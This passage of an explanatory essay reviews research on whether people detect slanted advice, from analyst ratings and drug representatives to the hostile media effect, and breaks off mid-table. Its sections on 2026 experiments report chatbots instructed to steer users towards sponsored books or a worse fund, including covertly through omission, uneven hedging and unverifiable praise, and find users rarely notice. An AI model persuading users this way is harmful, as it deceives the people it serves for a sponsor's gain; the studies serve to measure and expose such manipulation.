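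The stock market lets researchers compare people who received the same slanted advice. Analysts at brokerage firms rate shares on a scale from "strong sell" to "strong buy", and they have several reasons to rate too high. Buy ratings bring in more trading commission, and managers sometimes stop talking to analysts who criticise their company. The pressure is greater on "affiliated" analysts, whose bank has recently handled a share issue for the company. In *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004) found that under 5% of ratings were "sell" or "strong sell".

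They then looked at trading on the New York Stock Exchange in the two days around each new rating. They attributed trades under $20,000 to small investors and trades over $50,000 to large investors, mostly institutions. They took an unusual excess of trades started by buyers as a sign of buying pressure, and an unusual excess started by sellers as a sign of selling pressure.

| Unaffiliated analyst's rating | Large investors | Small investors |
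|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | Buy | Buy, about twice as strongly |
| Buy | No clear reaction | Buy |
| Hold | Sell | No clear reaction |
| Sell or strong sell | Sell | Sell |

Large investors read each positive or neutral analyst rating as if it were one step lower, while small investors took it literally. Large investors discounted positive ratings further when the analyst was affiliated, but small investors did not distinguish between affiliated and unaffiliated analysts. Over a year, a portfolio that literally followed affiliated analysts' ratings did 17.8% worse than expected given the market's performance, and one that followed unaffiliated analysts did 4.5% worse.

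Having better information, and so less need of analysts, might explain why large investors responded weakly to "buy", but not why they sold after "hold". Small investors may have found it hard to learn which analysts were affiliated. Malmendier and Shanthikumar accept that this contributes, but it can't explain why small investors ignored the upward lean in ratings generally. Small investors also showed no special reaction to firms that never handle share issues, even though those firms' independence is easy to see and their ratings leaned upwards the least. Trade size is an imperfect guide to who is trading, but the pattern also held when the researchers split the small trades into narrower bands.

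### Expecting slant but missing it

Most people know that a drug company's sales representative is trying to sell its drugs. Therapeutics Initiative's *Is prescribing information from sales representatives balanced?* (2014) reports that Canadian physicians commonly say they take the information "with a grain of salt". In interviews for *GPs' perceptions of their relationship with the pharmaceutical industry*, ten general practitioners called representatives biased, and one described the representatives' information as cherry-picked.

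Ziegler, Lew and Singer (1995), in *The Accuracy of Drug Information From Pharmaceutical Sales Representatives*, examined whether doctors notice false statements by sales representatives. They analysed 106 statements from 13 presentations at a teaching hospital, and counted a statement as false if it contradicted a standard drug reference or the representative's own materials. Twelve were false, and all of them favoured the drug being promoted. Of 27 physicians who had attended, only seven recalled hearing any false statement, and ten said that information from representatives influenced their prescribing.

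Seven in 27 isn't a standard hit rate, because the physicians answered from memory and weren't asked to judge each statement. There is also no false-alarm rate, so we can't compute d′. Still, most of the physicians remembered no errors, even though the errors were about medicines and came from people with an obvious motive.

The true statements were slanted too. All 15 statements that representatives made about competitors' drugs were accurate, but none was favourable. A doctor who checked every sentence against a reference book would have caught the twelve errors but missed this slant. Omission may be the larger problem. *Medicines Information and the Regulation of the Promotion of Pharmaceuticals* describes a study of 1,692 promotions to family doctors in Canada, the United States and France, in which representatives gave the minimum safety information only 2% of the time. Discounting what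 a representative says can make a doctor less enthusiastic about a drug, but it can't reveal a side effect that the representative left out.

### The Bayreuth fund experiment

Greubel and colleagues, whose chatbot steered people towards cheaper or more expensive index funds, also tested whether investors discount such advice when they know that someone profits from it. The online experiment ran in April and May 2026 with 3,700 participants, including those who played advisers and banks. In each of six periods, each investor received 100 units of play money (worth 25p) and decided how much to put into an index fund. They saw the exact fees of two providers, whose funds tracked the same index, only after making this decision.

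Provider A took 2 units from each purchase and 9% of the final value. Provider B took 6 units from each purchase but only 3% of the final value. An investor who puts in x per period therefore ends up with

A: (x − 2) × 0.91 × G

B: (x − 6) × 0.97 × G

where G is the combined growth of the six payments. G is the same for both funds, so it cannot affect which is better. Someone who invests 40 per period gets 34.6 × G from A and 33.0 × G from B. Someone who invests 100 gets 89.2 × G from A and 91.2 × G from B. The two are equal at about 66.7, so A is better below that amount and B above it, whatever the market does and however much the investor likes risk. Economists say that one fund dominates the other. This gives the experiment an unusually clear right answer.

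Some investors chose alone. Others first chatted with an adviser whom the researchers had set to promote one fund, picked at random.

| Adviser | Right choices when the adviser promoted the better fund | Right choices when the adviser promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrally presented chatbot | 87% | 34% |
| Bank's chatbot, with the bank's interest disclosed | 90% | 35% |
| Another participant on commission | 80% | 49% |
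| Self-described financial professional on commission | 82% | 38% |

Without advice, 64% chose correctly. In the bank version, a participant playing the bank received £2.50 if the investor chose the fund that the chatbot promoted, and human advisers could earn the same amount. The researchers told investors that a bonus depended on their choice, but didn't tell them its size or which fund triggered it.

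The disclosure had no measurable effect on the chatbot's influence. Investors didn't know which recommendation served the bank, so they couldn't discount in one direction, as the bank's customers could in the earlier example. But if an adviser always recommends the fund that pays it, and either fund is equally likely to be that one, the recommendation contains no information about which fund is better. An investor who suspected this should have ignored the recommendation and calculated which fund was better.

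Investors knew about the human advisers' bonus too, and those advisers had less influence. However, the experiment can't establish that people discount a human on commission but not a machine, because no group received advice from a human without a commission.

Chatbots also swayed people who seemed to know what they were doing. Those who invested at least 67 per period scored higher on financial literacy, and 88% of them chose correctly without advice, but only about 48% did when a chatbot promoted the worse fund. The 88% may overstate their skill, though. Provider B was the right choice for all of them and had the lower management fee, so anyone who just picked the lower fee would have been right. The same shortcut would explain why only 28% of those who invested less chose correctly alone, which is worse than guessing. Good advice raised that to 74% when it came from the neutral chatbot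 and to 86% when it came from the bank's.

Lack of skill partly explains why the humans were less persuasive than the chatbots. Professionals steered people towards the worse fund almost as well as the chatbots did, though only 200 investors met a professional, so the comparison is rough. Reluctance to mislead can't be the whole explanation, because humans were also less effective when they promoted the better fund and had nothing to feel guilty about.

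Greubel and colleagues searched the transcripts for other causes of the gap in success between chatbots and humans. Investors sent about as many messages to humans as to chatbots, usually just one. Chatbots mentioned the fees in 91% of conversations and humans in 81%, but the gap in success stayed at about 10 percentage points after the researchers controlled for the types of argument. Controlling for length, tone and readability did not shrink it either.

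The gap did shrink, from 12 points to 2, when the researchers allowed for how persuasive each transcript was. They had GPT-5 mini score persuasiveness from 1 to 9, and chatbots averaged 6.2 and humans 4.7. The gap rose to 6 points when they also included the language measures. This explanation is slightly circular, since it amounts to saying that the advice worked because it was persuasive. GPT-5 mini had also written the chatbots' advice, although a second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave similar results. Investors also knew whether they were talking to a machine, so some of the gap may come from trust in AI. Showing people the same text under different labels would separate the effect of that trust from the effect of the text.

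### What makes discounting easier

Knowing which way advice is slanted should make it much easier to discount. Newspaper readers and large investors knew the direction, but the Bayreuth investors did not, which may be why the disclosure failed. Still, small investors could have worked out the direction from the shortage of "sell" ratings, so this knowledge isn't enough if people don't think to use it.

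Malmendier and Shanthikumar suggest that institutions do better because their staff work on investments all day, see results more often and lose clients when they get it wrong. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists with more scientific experience found the trial less credible, while those who received visits from drug representatives found it more credible. Either the experience or the visits could be a cause or a consequence of how much they trusted the industry.

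Newspaper readers are harder to explain, because they have no special training and get no feedback on their votes. They may hardly need to reason about slant. Someone who has read the New York Times for years expects it to endorse the Democrat, and learns nothing new when it does. A small investor who looks up one company and finds a "buy" rating has no such expectation, and would need to see hundreds of ratings to form one.

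The kind of advice probably also matters. A share rating is a point on a scale, so an investor can discount it by a step without knowing anything about the company. Sales representatives and chatbots give reasons, which can be true even if the speaker earns a commission. A chatbot promoting Provider B to someone who invests 40 per period can truthfully say that B takes 3% at the end and A takes 9%. To resist, the investor has to notice that the chatbot left out the purchase fees, which are 15% of every payment for B and 5% for A.

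## Persuasion knowledge: recognising an attempt to sell

People must recognise advice as selling before they can discount it. The small investors who took "buy" ratings literally may never have seen them as selling. Consumer researchers have studied how people recognise selling since the 1990s. Adults know a good deal about how sellers work, but they don't use that knowledge unless something makes them suspect a sale. Advertisers can avoid suspicion by making an advertisement look like a news article or a friendly suggestion. Chatbots are also good at selling without raising suspicion. In a 2026 experiment, 61% of people chose a sponsored book when a chatbot pushed it, and only 22% said they had noticed any bias.

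### What people know about persuasion

*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people respond to someone who is trying to persuade them. In the model, people draw on what they know about the topic, the persuader and persuasion itself. A customer in a mattress shop may know a little about springs and foam, and that this salesman earns commission. Persuasion knowledge is more general and includes beliefs about which tactics sellers use, how those tactics work on the mind, whether they are fair, and what a customer can do about them. For example, the customer may know that shops tend to show an overpriced mattress first so that the next one looks cheap.

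Persuasion knowledge can partly make up for ignorance of the topic. Someone who knows nothing about mattresses can still recognise a sales trick, because car showrooms and phone shops use the same ones.

Suppose the salesman mentions that only two mattresses are left at this price. At first the customer takes this as information about the stock. If the customer then realises that salesmen say this to hurry people, the remark becomes evidence of what the salesman is trying to do. Friestad and Wright call this a change of meaning. It can happen even when the remark is true, so persuasion knowledge is one of the few defences that could work against slant made of true statements.

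The customer then has to respond, which Friestad and Wright call coping. Coping can mean resisting, but it also includes analysing and interpreting what the salesman said. The customer might ask to see the stock, come back tomorrow, or buy the mattress anyway because it is the right one. A customer who recognises the tactic still has to work out which response is best and how much to discount the salesman's praise.

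### When people use what they know

Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, argue that customers apply this knowledge to a salesperson once they infer that the salesperson may be acting out of a wish to persuade. They say this inference depends on the motive coming to mind easily and the customer having attention to spare.

A compliment from a shop assistant shows how both conditions work. If the assistant says that a coat looks wonderful while the customer is still deciding, the sale is an obvious motive. It is a less obvious motive if the customer has already paid. A customer who is still deciding is also busy looking in the mirror, answering questions and thinking about the price. A friend who is only watching should find it easier to recognise the compliment as an attempt to sell.

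Someone asking a chatbot for a recommendation is in the customer's position. They have to describe what they want and read the replies, and usually nothing on the screen makes them think of a sponsor.

Persuasion knowledge differs from general cynicism, which is just a low threshold for calling things slanted. Useful persuasion knowledge would raise d′, because it would make people suspicious of some sales pitches and reassure them about others. In four studies, *Beyond Skepticism* showed that customers who use persuasion knowledge can find a seller more credible. This makes sense, since a customer who understands selling knows that a full refund guarantee would ruin a shop that sold bad mattresses.

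Most research, however, has found the opposite effect. In their meta-analysis *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), Martin Eisend and Farid Tarrahi report that in most studies persuasion knowledge led people to cope more and to think less of what the marketer did, although the results varied considerably. This is hard to interpret because cynics would also think less of the marketer, so a drop in people's opinion doesn't show that they became better at telling honest sellers from dishonest ones.

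### Advertisements that look like articles

Native advertising is paid content that resembles the articles or posts around it, and few readers recognise it. The University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize* reports that fewer than one in five do, and Boston University's *Content Confusion in an Era of Fake News* reports that typically fewer than one in four do on news sites. Boston University also describes a study of about 800 American residents in which under 10% recognised an article as commercial despite its disclosure. Amazeen and Muddiman, in *Saving Media or Trading on Trust*, also found that labels often fail, but that "inoculating" readers raised recognition.

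These are hit rates without false-alarm rates, so they may understate how well readers can tell advertisements from news. If only 2% of readers would take an ordinary news story for an advertisement, a hit rate of 10% gives a d′ of 0.77. In that case, the hit rate is low mostly because readers rarely think of advertising while reading the news.

People can also recognise an advertisement without understanding what it is for. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) pooled 57 data sets and examined recognition and understanding separately. People who recognised content as advertising remembered the brand better, but recognition alone made almost no difference to their opinion of it (a standardised effect of 0.02 in the researchers' model). People who understood that the content was meant to persuade them thought less of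 the brand. In the same model, someone one standard deviation higher in this understanding rated the brand about a third of a standard deviation lower.

The correlation between recognising and understanding was only 0.34, so many people do one without much of the other. That estimate rests on four results, and the direction of cause is uncertain, because someone who already dislikes a brand may be quicker to see a motive. The distinction still seems important, because a reader can notice the word "advertisement" or a small logo and then read the text exactly as before. In Friestad and Wright's terms, the meaning of the text hasn't changed for that reader.

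### A chatbot that sells books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether people recognise when a chatbot is trying to sell them something. In January and February 2026, 2,012 American e-book readers each chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 popular titles, to receive after the study. The software randomly picked a fifth of the titles each reader saw and treated them as sponsored.

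There were five groups of about 400 people. One used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. Another used a chatbot that showed the sponsored book first but used the catalogue's own wording to describe every book. In the other three groups, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose the sponsored book. In the first of these, they didn't tell it to be subtle, but they didn't allow it to mention sponsorship. In the second, they warned people that the chatbot would promote some books, and labelled each of those books "Sponsored". In the third, they told the chatbot to persuade people without their noticing. Each chatbot ran on one of five leading models of the time, and the results didn't differ significantly between models.

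| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Sponsored share of the books those people named | Composite score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot persuades | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot persuades, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
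| Chatbot persuades and hides it | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

Random choice would have produced 20% in the first column of figures. The search page's 22.4% is close enough to that to be chance, so listing the sponsored books first made little difference. Most of the effect came from the words the chatbot wrote.

After people made their choice, Salvi and colleagues asked them whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then saw all the books from their session and picked out the ones that the chatbot or search page had seemed to favour. The composite score in the last column combines the two answers. It is the share of the books a person picked out that were sponsored, or zero if they reported no bias.

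A composite score of 18% could mean that 18% of people noticed the bias and named the right books every time, or that 90% noticed something and then guessed, with a 20% chance of being right. The separate columns show that the result is much closer to the first case, since most people noticed nothing, but the few who did usually knew which book the chatbot was pushing. An overseer would find their complaints quite informative but would not receive many of them.

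### How well did people detect it?

The experiment had no completely fair adviser, because every group saw sponsored books in a favourable position. The closest was the chatbot that listed the sponsored book first but described all the books neutrally, which 10.7% of people called biased. Using this as the false-alarm rate gives a d′ of 0.48 for the persuading chatbot and 0.19 for the one that hid its persuasion, compared with Bond and DePaulo's average of 0.24 for lie detection. Both chatbot values might be slightly higher if measured against a fair chatbot, but people were clearly poor at detecting the slant.

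The difference between 14.6% and 10.7% could be due to chance, so the yes-or-no question alone gives no firm evidence that anyone detected the hidden persuasion. The follow-up question does give firm evidence that some people noticed it. Among those who reported bias, people in the hidden-persuasion group named sponsored books 68% of the time, compared with 38% in the group with neutral descriptions.

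In the open persuasion group, 61% of people chose a sponsored book and 22% reported bias. Even if everyone who reported bias also chose a sponsored book, at least 39% of the group chose one without reporting bias. With hidden persuasion, the minimum was 26%. Some of these people would have chosen the same book from a neutral list, but with placement alone, the share choosing a sponsored book never exceeded 27%.

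Some people who answered "no" may still have noticed the promotion. In the group with labels and a warning, only 40% reported bias, although the researchers had told all of them that the chatbot would promote certain books. Some may have thought that open advertising isn't "bias". Salvi and colleagues suggest that people knew from the label that the book was sponsored but didn't connect this with the chatbot's arguments, so they didn't recognise the praise as a sales pitch. That would fit the gap that Eisend and colleagues found between recognising an advertisement and understanding its purpose.

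The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with labels than without, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with a fall of as much as 15 points, so labels may help somewhat. The two groups also took part in separate rounds, in January and in February. With labels, more than half still chose a book marked "Sponsored". Unlike the Bayreuth investors, who could not tell which fund earned somebody a bonus, these readers could see which book the chatbot was promoting. Knowing the direction of slant is apparently not enough to make people discount the advice, at least when the choice matters as little as this one.

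### Praise for one book, doubts about the others

The persuading chatbot rarely told outright lies about the sponsored books. Claims that the catalogue contradicted, such as an invented award, were only 3 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than of other books. Plausible but uncheckable claims about a book's reputation were 43 points more common. The chatbot also linked sponsored books to the reader's stated tastes more often, by 65 points, and wrote an average of 67 more words about each.

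The chatbot's treatment of the other books may have mattered more. It was 55 points more likely to attach a warning or reservation to an unsponsored book, and it often gave these books only a flat line of description. Salvi and colleagues found that readers were more likely to choose the sponsored book in conversations with more of this uneven hedging and neglect. This doesn't prove that the tactics caused the choice, because the chatbot chose them in response to each reader. But people could easily miss such tactics, because persuasion knowledge is largely knowledge of how sellers praise things, and a dull sentence about a rival book doesn't look like praise. To recognise it as a tactic, a reader has to compare the descriptions.

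When the models had to hide their intent, they used each tactic less. They still linked the sponsored book to the reader's tastes more often than the other books, but the gap fell from 65 points to 33, and the gap in flat descriptions nearly disappeared. As a result, they persuaded fewer people. Compared with the chatbot that only listed the sponsored book first, open persuasion moved an extra 34 people in every hundred towards that book, and hidden persuasion moved an extra 14. A company that hid its persuasion to avoid complaints would therefore lose more than half of the effect, but that may be worthwhile if users who noticed would leave.

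### Did the sponsored books suit people just as well?

The software picked the sponsored books at random, so they were on average no worse than the others. The chatbot's advice was still slanted, but it may not have harmed anyone, because readers who followed it could still have ended up with a good book.

Some harm is likely because, when a reader sees five books, the sponsored one will be the best match only a fifth of the time. Readers who followed the chatbot's enthusiastic recommendation therefore gave up some of the benefit of choosing for themselves.

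Salvi and colleagues looked for such harm by offering people a dollar in place of their book. If the chatbot had talked people into books they didn't want, more of them should have taken the money, but they didn't. In the open persuasion group, 37.6% kept the book, compared with 33.1% of those who used the search page and 30.3% of those who used the neutral chatbot, and none of the differences was statistically significant. People in every group were about equally confident that their book was a good fit. The researchers conclude that the chatbots genuinely convinced people.

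But this is a weak test. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet about two thirds of people preferred a dollar to the book they had chosen. When the researchers offered two dollars in a pilot, almost everyone took it. So most people valued their chosen book at less than a dollar, and they would have lost even less by getting their second or third choice. Nobody had read the book yet, either, so people who kept it were relying on a description the chatbot had written to make it attractive.

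The researchers then told everyone which books had been sponsored and repeated the offer. In the open persuasion group, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book now took the dollar, and five who had taken the dollar now chose the book. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, by 3 points with the neutral chatbot and by a statistically insignificant 1 point with the search page.

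People may have switched because they now trusted the description less, or because the experimenters' trick annoyed them. Annoyance probably explains some of it, because the share also fell in the group whose chatbot had described every book neutrally. The fall in the labelled group is more puzzling, since those readers had already been told which books were sponsored. Either they hadn't taken in the labels, or hearing the experiment described as a study of manipulation put them off. But in every group, most people who had earlier kept their book still kept it, which seems reasonable for a cheap e-book. Salvi and colleagues point out that they tested only one kind of product in one session, and the same persuasion could cost people far more if it concerned a loan.

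### Advertising in commercial chatbots

Brian Jay Tang and Kang Shin, computer scientists at the University of Michigan, had run a smaller experiment on this, described in Inside Retail's *Has a chatbot slipped an ad into its response*. They asked 179 people to do everyday tasks with an ordinary chatbot, one that slipped advertisements into its answers, or one that also labelled them clearly. Someone who asked for a diet and exercise plan, for example, might get a suggestion to count calories with a particular app. Half of the people who saw labelled advertisements said they hadn't noticed any advertising language. That is probably only about 30 people, but the result agrees with the low figure for the labelled group in the book experiment.

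The advertisements made the chatbot 3 to 4% worse at many tasks, yet many users preferred the answers with advertisements and called them friendlier and more helpful. Salvi and colleagues' readers, by contrast, rated their experience with the persuading chatbot the same as with the neutral one, at 4.16 out of 5, and rated the search page at 3.85.

Commercial chatbots already carry advertising. According to Inside Retail, Microsoft began showing ads in Bing Chat, now Copilot, in 2023, and Google and OpenAI have since experimented with them. Meta uses people's conversations with its AI to choose which ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. In spring 2026 OpenAI was introducing ads in ChatGPT and said it would not let them alter the chatbot's replies.

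That promise covers persuasive text, which more than doubled the share of people who chose the sponsored book in the book experiment. Putting the book first barely changed what people chose. Users would struggle to tell whether a company had broken such a promise, since only 15% of participants reported bias when the chatbot was trying to hide it.

Tang and Shin advise users to look for words such as "sponsored", which American rules require, and to be wary of little-known brands and sudden changes of tone. This should catch clumsy advertisements, but not a famous brand that pays for a recommendation or a chatbot that keeps its tone even. Readers of the book descriptions would have done better to check what the chatbot wrote about the alternatives. Even when it was hiding its intent, it wrote an average of 29 more words about the sponsored book and was much more likely to express doubts about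 the others.

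## The hostile media effect: seeing slant in balanced advice

Most of the book buyers missed real slant, but news audiences often see slant in a balanced report. *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985) describes two letters that Time magazine printed in 1980 about the same profile of Ronald Reagan. One reader called it a hatchet job, and the other asked why the magazine hadn't simply endorsed him. Researchers call it the hostile media effect when opposed partisans each find the same coverage biased against their own side. At least one side must be wrong, because a report can't lean both ways overall. But partisans who disagree about whether a report is fair may still agree about which of two reports leans further to the right, so their judgments still carry some information.

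### The Beirut experiment

In September 1982, Christian militiamen massacred civilians in two refugee camps in Beirut, soon after Israeli troops moved into the west of the city. Vallone and colleagues showed 144 Stanford students the same six American television reports, 36 minutes in all, about the massacre and Israel's responsibility for it, and then asked them questions about the reports. Of the students, 68 described themselves as generally pro-Israeli, 27 as pro-Arab and 49 as neutral or mixed.

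| Average answer | Pro-Israeli students | Neutral students | Pro-Arab students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would become more negative towards Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

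The two sides disagreed about the fairness of the reports and also gave different accounts of what they contained. Each side expected the reports to turn neutral viewers against it.

The researchers had no independent measure of whether the coverage was fair. The neutral students' answers were closer to those of the pro-Israeli students, which might suggest that the coverage really was hostile to Israel. But neutral students who knew as much about the conflict as a typical partisan gave ratings about midway between the two sides. The two partisan ratings average 4.8, almost exactly "fair", but that would be good evidence of fairness only if both sides were equally far from the truth.

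On both sides, students who said they knew more about the conflict saw more hostility (r = 0.31 among pro-Israeli students and 0.41 among pro-Arab students). This makes slant harder to judge, because people who know a subject are the ones who can notice what a report leaves out. Well-informed partisans probably know best the facts that help their own side, so each side notices different omissions. Knowledge was also closely correlated with emotional involvement, and the experiment can't fully separate the two.

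### How large the effect is

The effect doesn't always appear. Three days before the 1980 presidential election, Vallone and colleagues telephoned 160 registered voters, and 66% said the media had generally been fair. Of those who saw favouritism, 89% thought it went against their own candidate. After the election, the researchers asked Carter and Reagan supporters to rate particular articles and found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few of these supporters had strong feelings about either candidate, and most had lost interest in the campaign.

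Krismer's master's thesis at the University of Vienna, *The Hostile Media Effect* (2020), reviews the later research. An earlier meta-analysis by Hansen and Kim (2011) pooled 34 studies and found an average correlation of 0.30, equivalent to a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations between the two sides' ratings. Krismer applied stricter rules, keeping only studies in which both sides judged the same item and could say which way it leaned. The remaining 23 studies showed a gap of 0.67 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.93).

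Suppose we pick one partisan at random from each side and ask both about the same report. With a gap of 0.67 standard deviations, there is a 68% chance that each sees the report as more hostile to their own side than the other person does. Without any effect, the chance would be 50%. The most famous demonstration, the Beirut experiment, is also the least typical. Its gap of 2.24 standard deviations was the largest of the 46 results in Krismer's analysis and makes the chance 94%.

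Krismer found that the effect has shrunk over the years, but the Beirut study probably accounts for much of this trend, since it is 16 years older than any other study in the set. Hansen and Kim found a stronger effect among people who were more involved in the issue, but Krismer did not. Krismer could only sort studies by involvement roughly, based on whether they had left out people with middling opinions, so it is still unclear whether involvement strengthens the effect.

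### Where readers put the middle

Naive realism is people's belief that they see the world as it is, so anyone who disagrees must be ignorant, irrational or biased. In a Washington Post article, Lee Ross, one of the researchers behind the Beirut experiment, gave the example of one person who thinks the world is black and another who thinks it is white. Both will call a third person biased for saying it is grey. According to Big Think's *The Psychology of Why the Right and the Left Believe in Media Bias*, people with strong feelings about an issue tend to think that their own side reached its views by objective analysis and that ideology influences the other side more. A related habit is thinking oneself less prone to bias than other people, which Pronin, Lin and Ross named the "bias blind spot" in 2002.

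A reader who takes their own position as the neutral point will judge slant by subtraction:

perceived slant = the source's position − the reader's own position

Two hypothetical readers are at −4 and +4 on a scale from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right), where 0 is balanced. They read three articles.

| Article | Actual position | Slant perceived by the reader at −4 | Slant perceived by the reader at +4 |
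|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 to the right | 4 to the left |
| B | +3 | 7 to the right | 1 to the left |
| C | +6 | 10 to the right | 2 to the right |

Article A is perfectly balanced, and the readers make opposite complaints about it.

The readers in this example agree about what each article says and differ only in the standard they apply, but the Beirut students also differed about the content. In the example, if the left-leaning reader took article A to be at +2, the perceived slant would rise from 4 to 6. When Vallone and colleagues controlled statistically for differences in perceived content, the two sides still disagreed about bias, so different standards and different perceptions both seem to contribute.

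Partisans could take different content from the same article in two ways. Suppose an article gives three arguments for gun regulation and three against. In selective recall, a gun owner might remember all three arguments for regulation but only one against. In selective categorisation, the gun owner might remember all six but see a police officer's cautious remark as hostile to gun owners, while a campaigner for regulation sees it as friendly to gun owners. Big Think reports that researchers favour selective categorisation as the explanation.

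Vallone and colleagues doubted that partisans merely labelled the same facts differently, because both sides thought the coverage would turn neutral viewers against them. This objection seems weak, because a student who took a piece of film as an attack on Israel would expect it to turn neutral viewers against Israel.

Neither mechanism explains why partisans see hostility rather than support. In 1979 Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment the same two studies, which had conflicting results. Each side accepted the study that supported its view, criticized the other, and became more confident in that view. Both sides in that experiment saw the mixed evidence as supporting them, while both sides in the Beirut experiment saw the same kind of evidence as hostile.

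Audience size may explain the difference. People tend to think that mass media influence others more than themselves, so a mixed report on national television may worry them in a way that a scientific paper doesn't. *Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* (2025) describes a 2006 experiment in which Gunther and Liebhart gave partisans an article about genetically modified food. The hostile media effect was strong when the article was attributed to a journalist and absent when it was attributed to a student. In Krismer's analysis, the gap averaged 0.71 standard deviations for items with a wide audience and 0.20 for the rest, but the second group had only five results and the difference was not statistically significant. If audience size is the explanation, people should see less hostility in a chatbot's private answer than in the same words on a newspaper's front page.

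### Disagreeing about fairness, agreeing about order

Researchers distinguish an absolute from a relative hostile media effect. Article A in the table produces the absolute effect, because the readers disagree about the direction of the slant. Article C produces the relative effect, because both readers say it leans right but the left-leaning reader thinks it leans much further right. In Krismer's analysis, the absolute effect averaged 0.83 standard deviations and the relative effect 0.35, though this difference wasn't statistically significant either.

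Both readers also put the three articles in the same order, and both see a difference of 3 between A and B. The reader's own position cancels out when we subtract one judgment from another:

(B − reader) − (A − reader) = B − A

Readers can misjudge whether articles are fair and still correctly identify which one leans further to one side. We should therefore learn more by asking partisans to compare two answers to the same question than by asking them whether one answer is biased. But the comparison can't show which answer is fair, because both may lean the same way.

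Averaging the two readers' judgments in the table gives 0, 3 and 6, which are the true positions. This works only because the readers are equally far from the middle on opposite sides. If four in five readers were at +4, on average they would all together judge article A to lean left by 2.4. This is one reason to use panels balanced by party.

Complaints may be a worse guide than ratings to which sources are more slanted. The Washington Post article reports that obviously biased sources usually draw fewer accusations of bias than reports that explore both sides, perhaps because people see no point in complaining about obvious propaganda. Someone who counted complaints could therefore conclude that a balanced source was more slanted than a biased one.

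### The name on the story

Readers also judge slant by who published a story. For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Baum and Gussin (2008) asked people to evaluate a news report about the 2004 presidential election, labeled as coming from CNN, Fox or an invented television station. The station's name heavily influenced how much bias people perceived, and Baum and Gussin concluded that people sometimes "create" bias where none exists.

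News Co/Lab's *How media brands affect people's trust in news* (2018) describes a similar experiment by Gallup and the Knight Foundation. Participants rated recent articles from Vox, the New York Times, the Associated Press, Fox News and Breitbart, with or without the outlet's name. They trusted the articles less when the outlet was named. Benton Institute's *Biased News Media or Biased Readers?* reports on research of this kind in which the people who most distrusted the news media tended to be the most biased readers. These people are probably also the most likely to report slant.

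Judging a story by its outlet can be reasonable because the text often contains little evidence of slant. Suppose half of one station's reports are slanted, but only a tenth of another's are. As in an earlier example, a viewer calls 54% of slanted reports and 30% of fair ones slanted. The table shows the probability the viewer should give to a particular report being slanted.

| | Report seems slanted | Report seems fair |
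|---|---|---|
| From the station with the worse record | 64% | 40% |
| From the station with the better record | 17% | 7% |

The viewer should be more suspicious of a seemingly fair report from the worse station than of a seemingly slanted one from the better station. So relying heavily on the station's name can be rational if the station deserves its reputation. But a viewer who does this is mostly judging the station rather than the particular report, and that judgment gives the station's editors little they could use to correct the report.

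By contrast, partisans in a survey experiment by Kaufhold (2024) found content from the other side hostile, but did not find Fox News or MSNBC hostile as outlets. The experiment included 1,332 Americans, most of them Democrats or Republicans. The content was openly partisan, which gave people more to react to. A source's name may matter most when the text itself gives people little reason to suspect slant.

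Some of the slant readers perceive may come from the readers themselves rather than from the text or the outlet. Nieman Lab describes research in which the amount of bias people saw depended on which of their own identities they had in mind.

### When trust follows agreement

In *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024) model how readers decide which outlets to trust. The readers in the model judge outlets sensibly except for one small blind spot, but they still end up distrusting fair sources.

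In the model, a reader considers a long series of questions, such as how well masks stop disease or how much fraud there was in an election, and never learns the true answers. The reader can judge a source only by comparing its reports with conclusions from their own reasoning and experience. These conclusions are a poor guide to the truth and lean slightly towards one party's positions. The model represents the bias blind spot by assuming that the reader believes these conclusions don't lean at all.

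Let *a* be the correlation between the reader's own conclusions and the truth, and *b* their lean, which is positive towards conservative positions and negative towards liberal ones. Let α and β be the same two quantities for the source. The reader can observe how closely the source's reports agree with their own conclusions, and this correlation is *a*α + *b*β. Because the reader assumes that *b* is zero, all agreement looks like a sign of the source's accuracy. The reader divides it by *a* and arrives at

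trust = α + (*b*/*a*)β

Trust here means how accurate the reader thinks the source is. A small lean can badly distort that trust if the reader's own conclusions are a weak guide to the truth, because the distortion depends on the size of the lean relative to how well those conclusions track the truth.

The reader makes a second mistake about the sources' lean. A right-leaning reader sees that their own conclusions often match conservative positions. Since the reader thinks these conclusions are unbiased, it seems to follow that conservatives are right more often than liberals. An honest source should then lean conservative too, and one that doesn't looks liberal:

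perceived bias = (β − (*b*/*a*) × trust) / √(1 − (*b*/*a*)²)

The table applies both formulas to readers whose own conclusions correlate at 0.2 with the truth and lean 0.1 to the right or left. Negative numbers mean a bias to the left.

| Source | True accuracy | True bias | Right reader's trust | Left reader's trust | Bias perceived by right reader | Bias perceived by left reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
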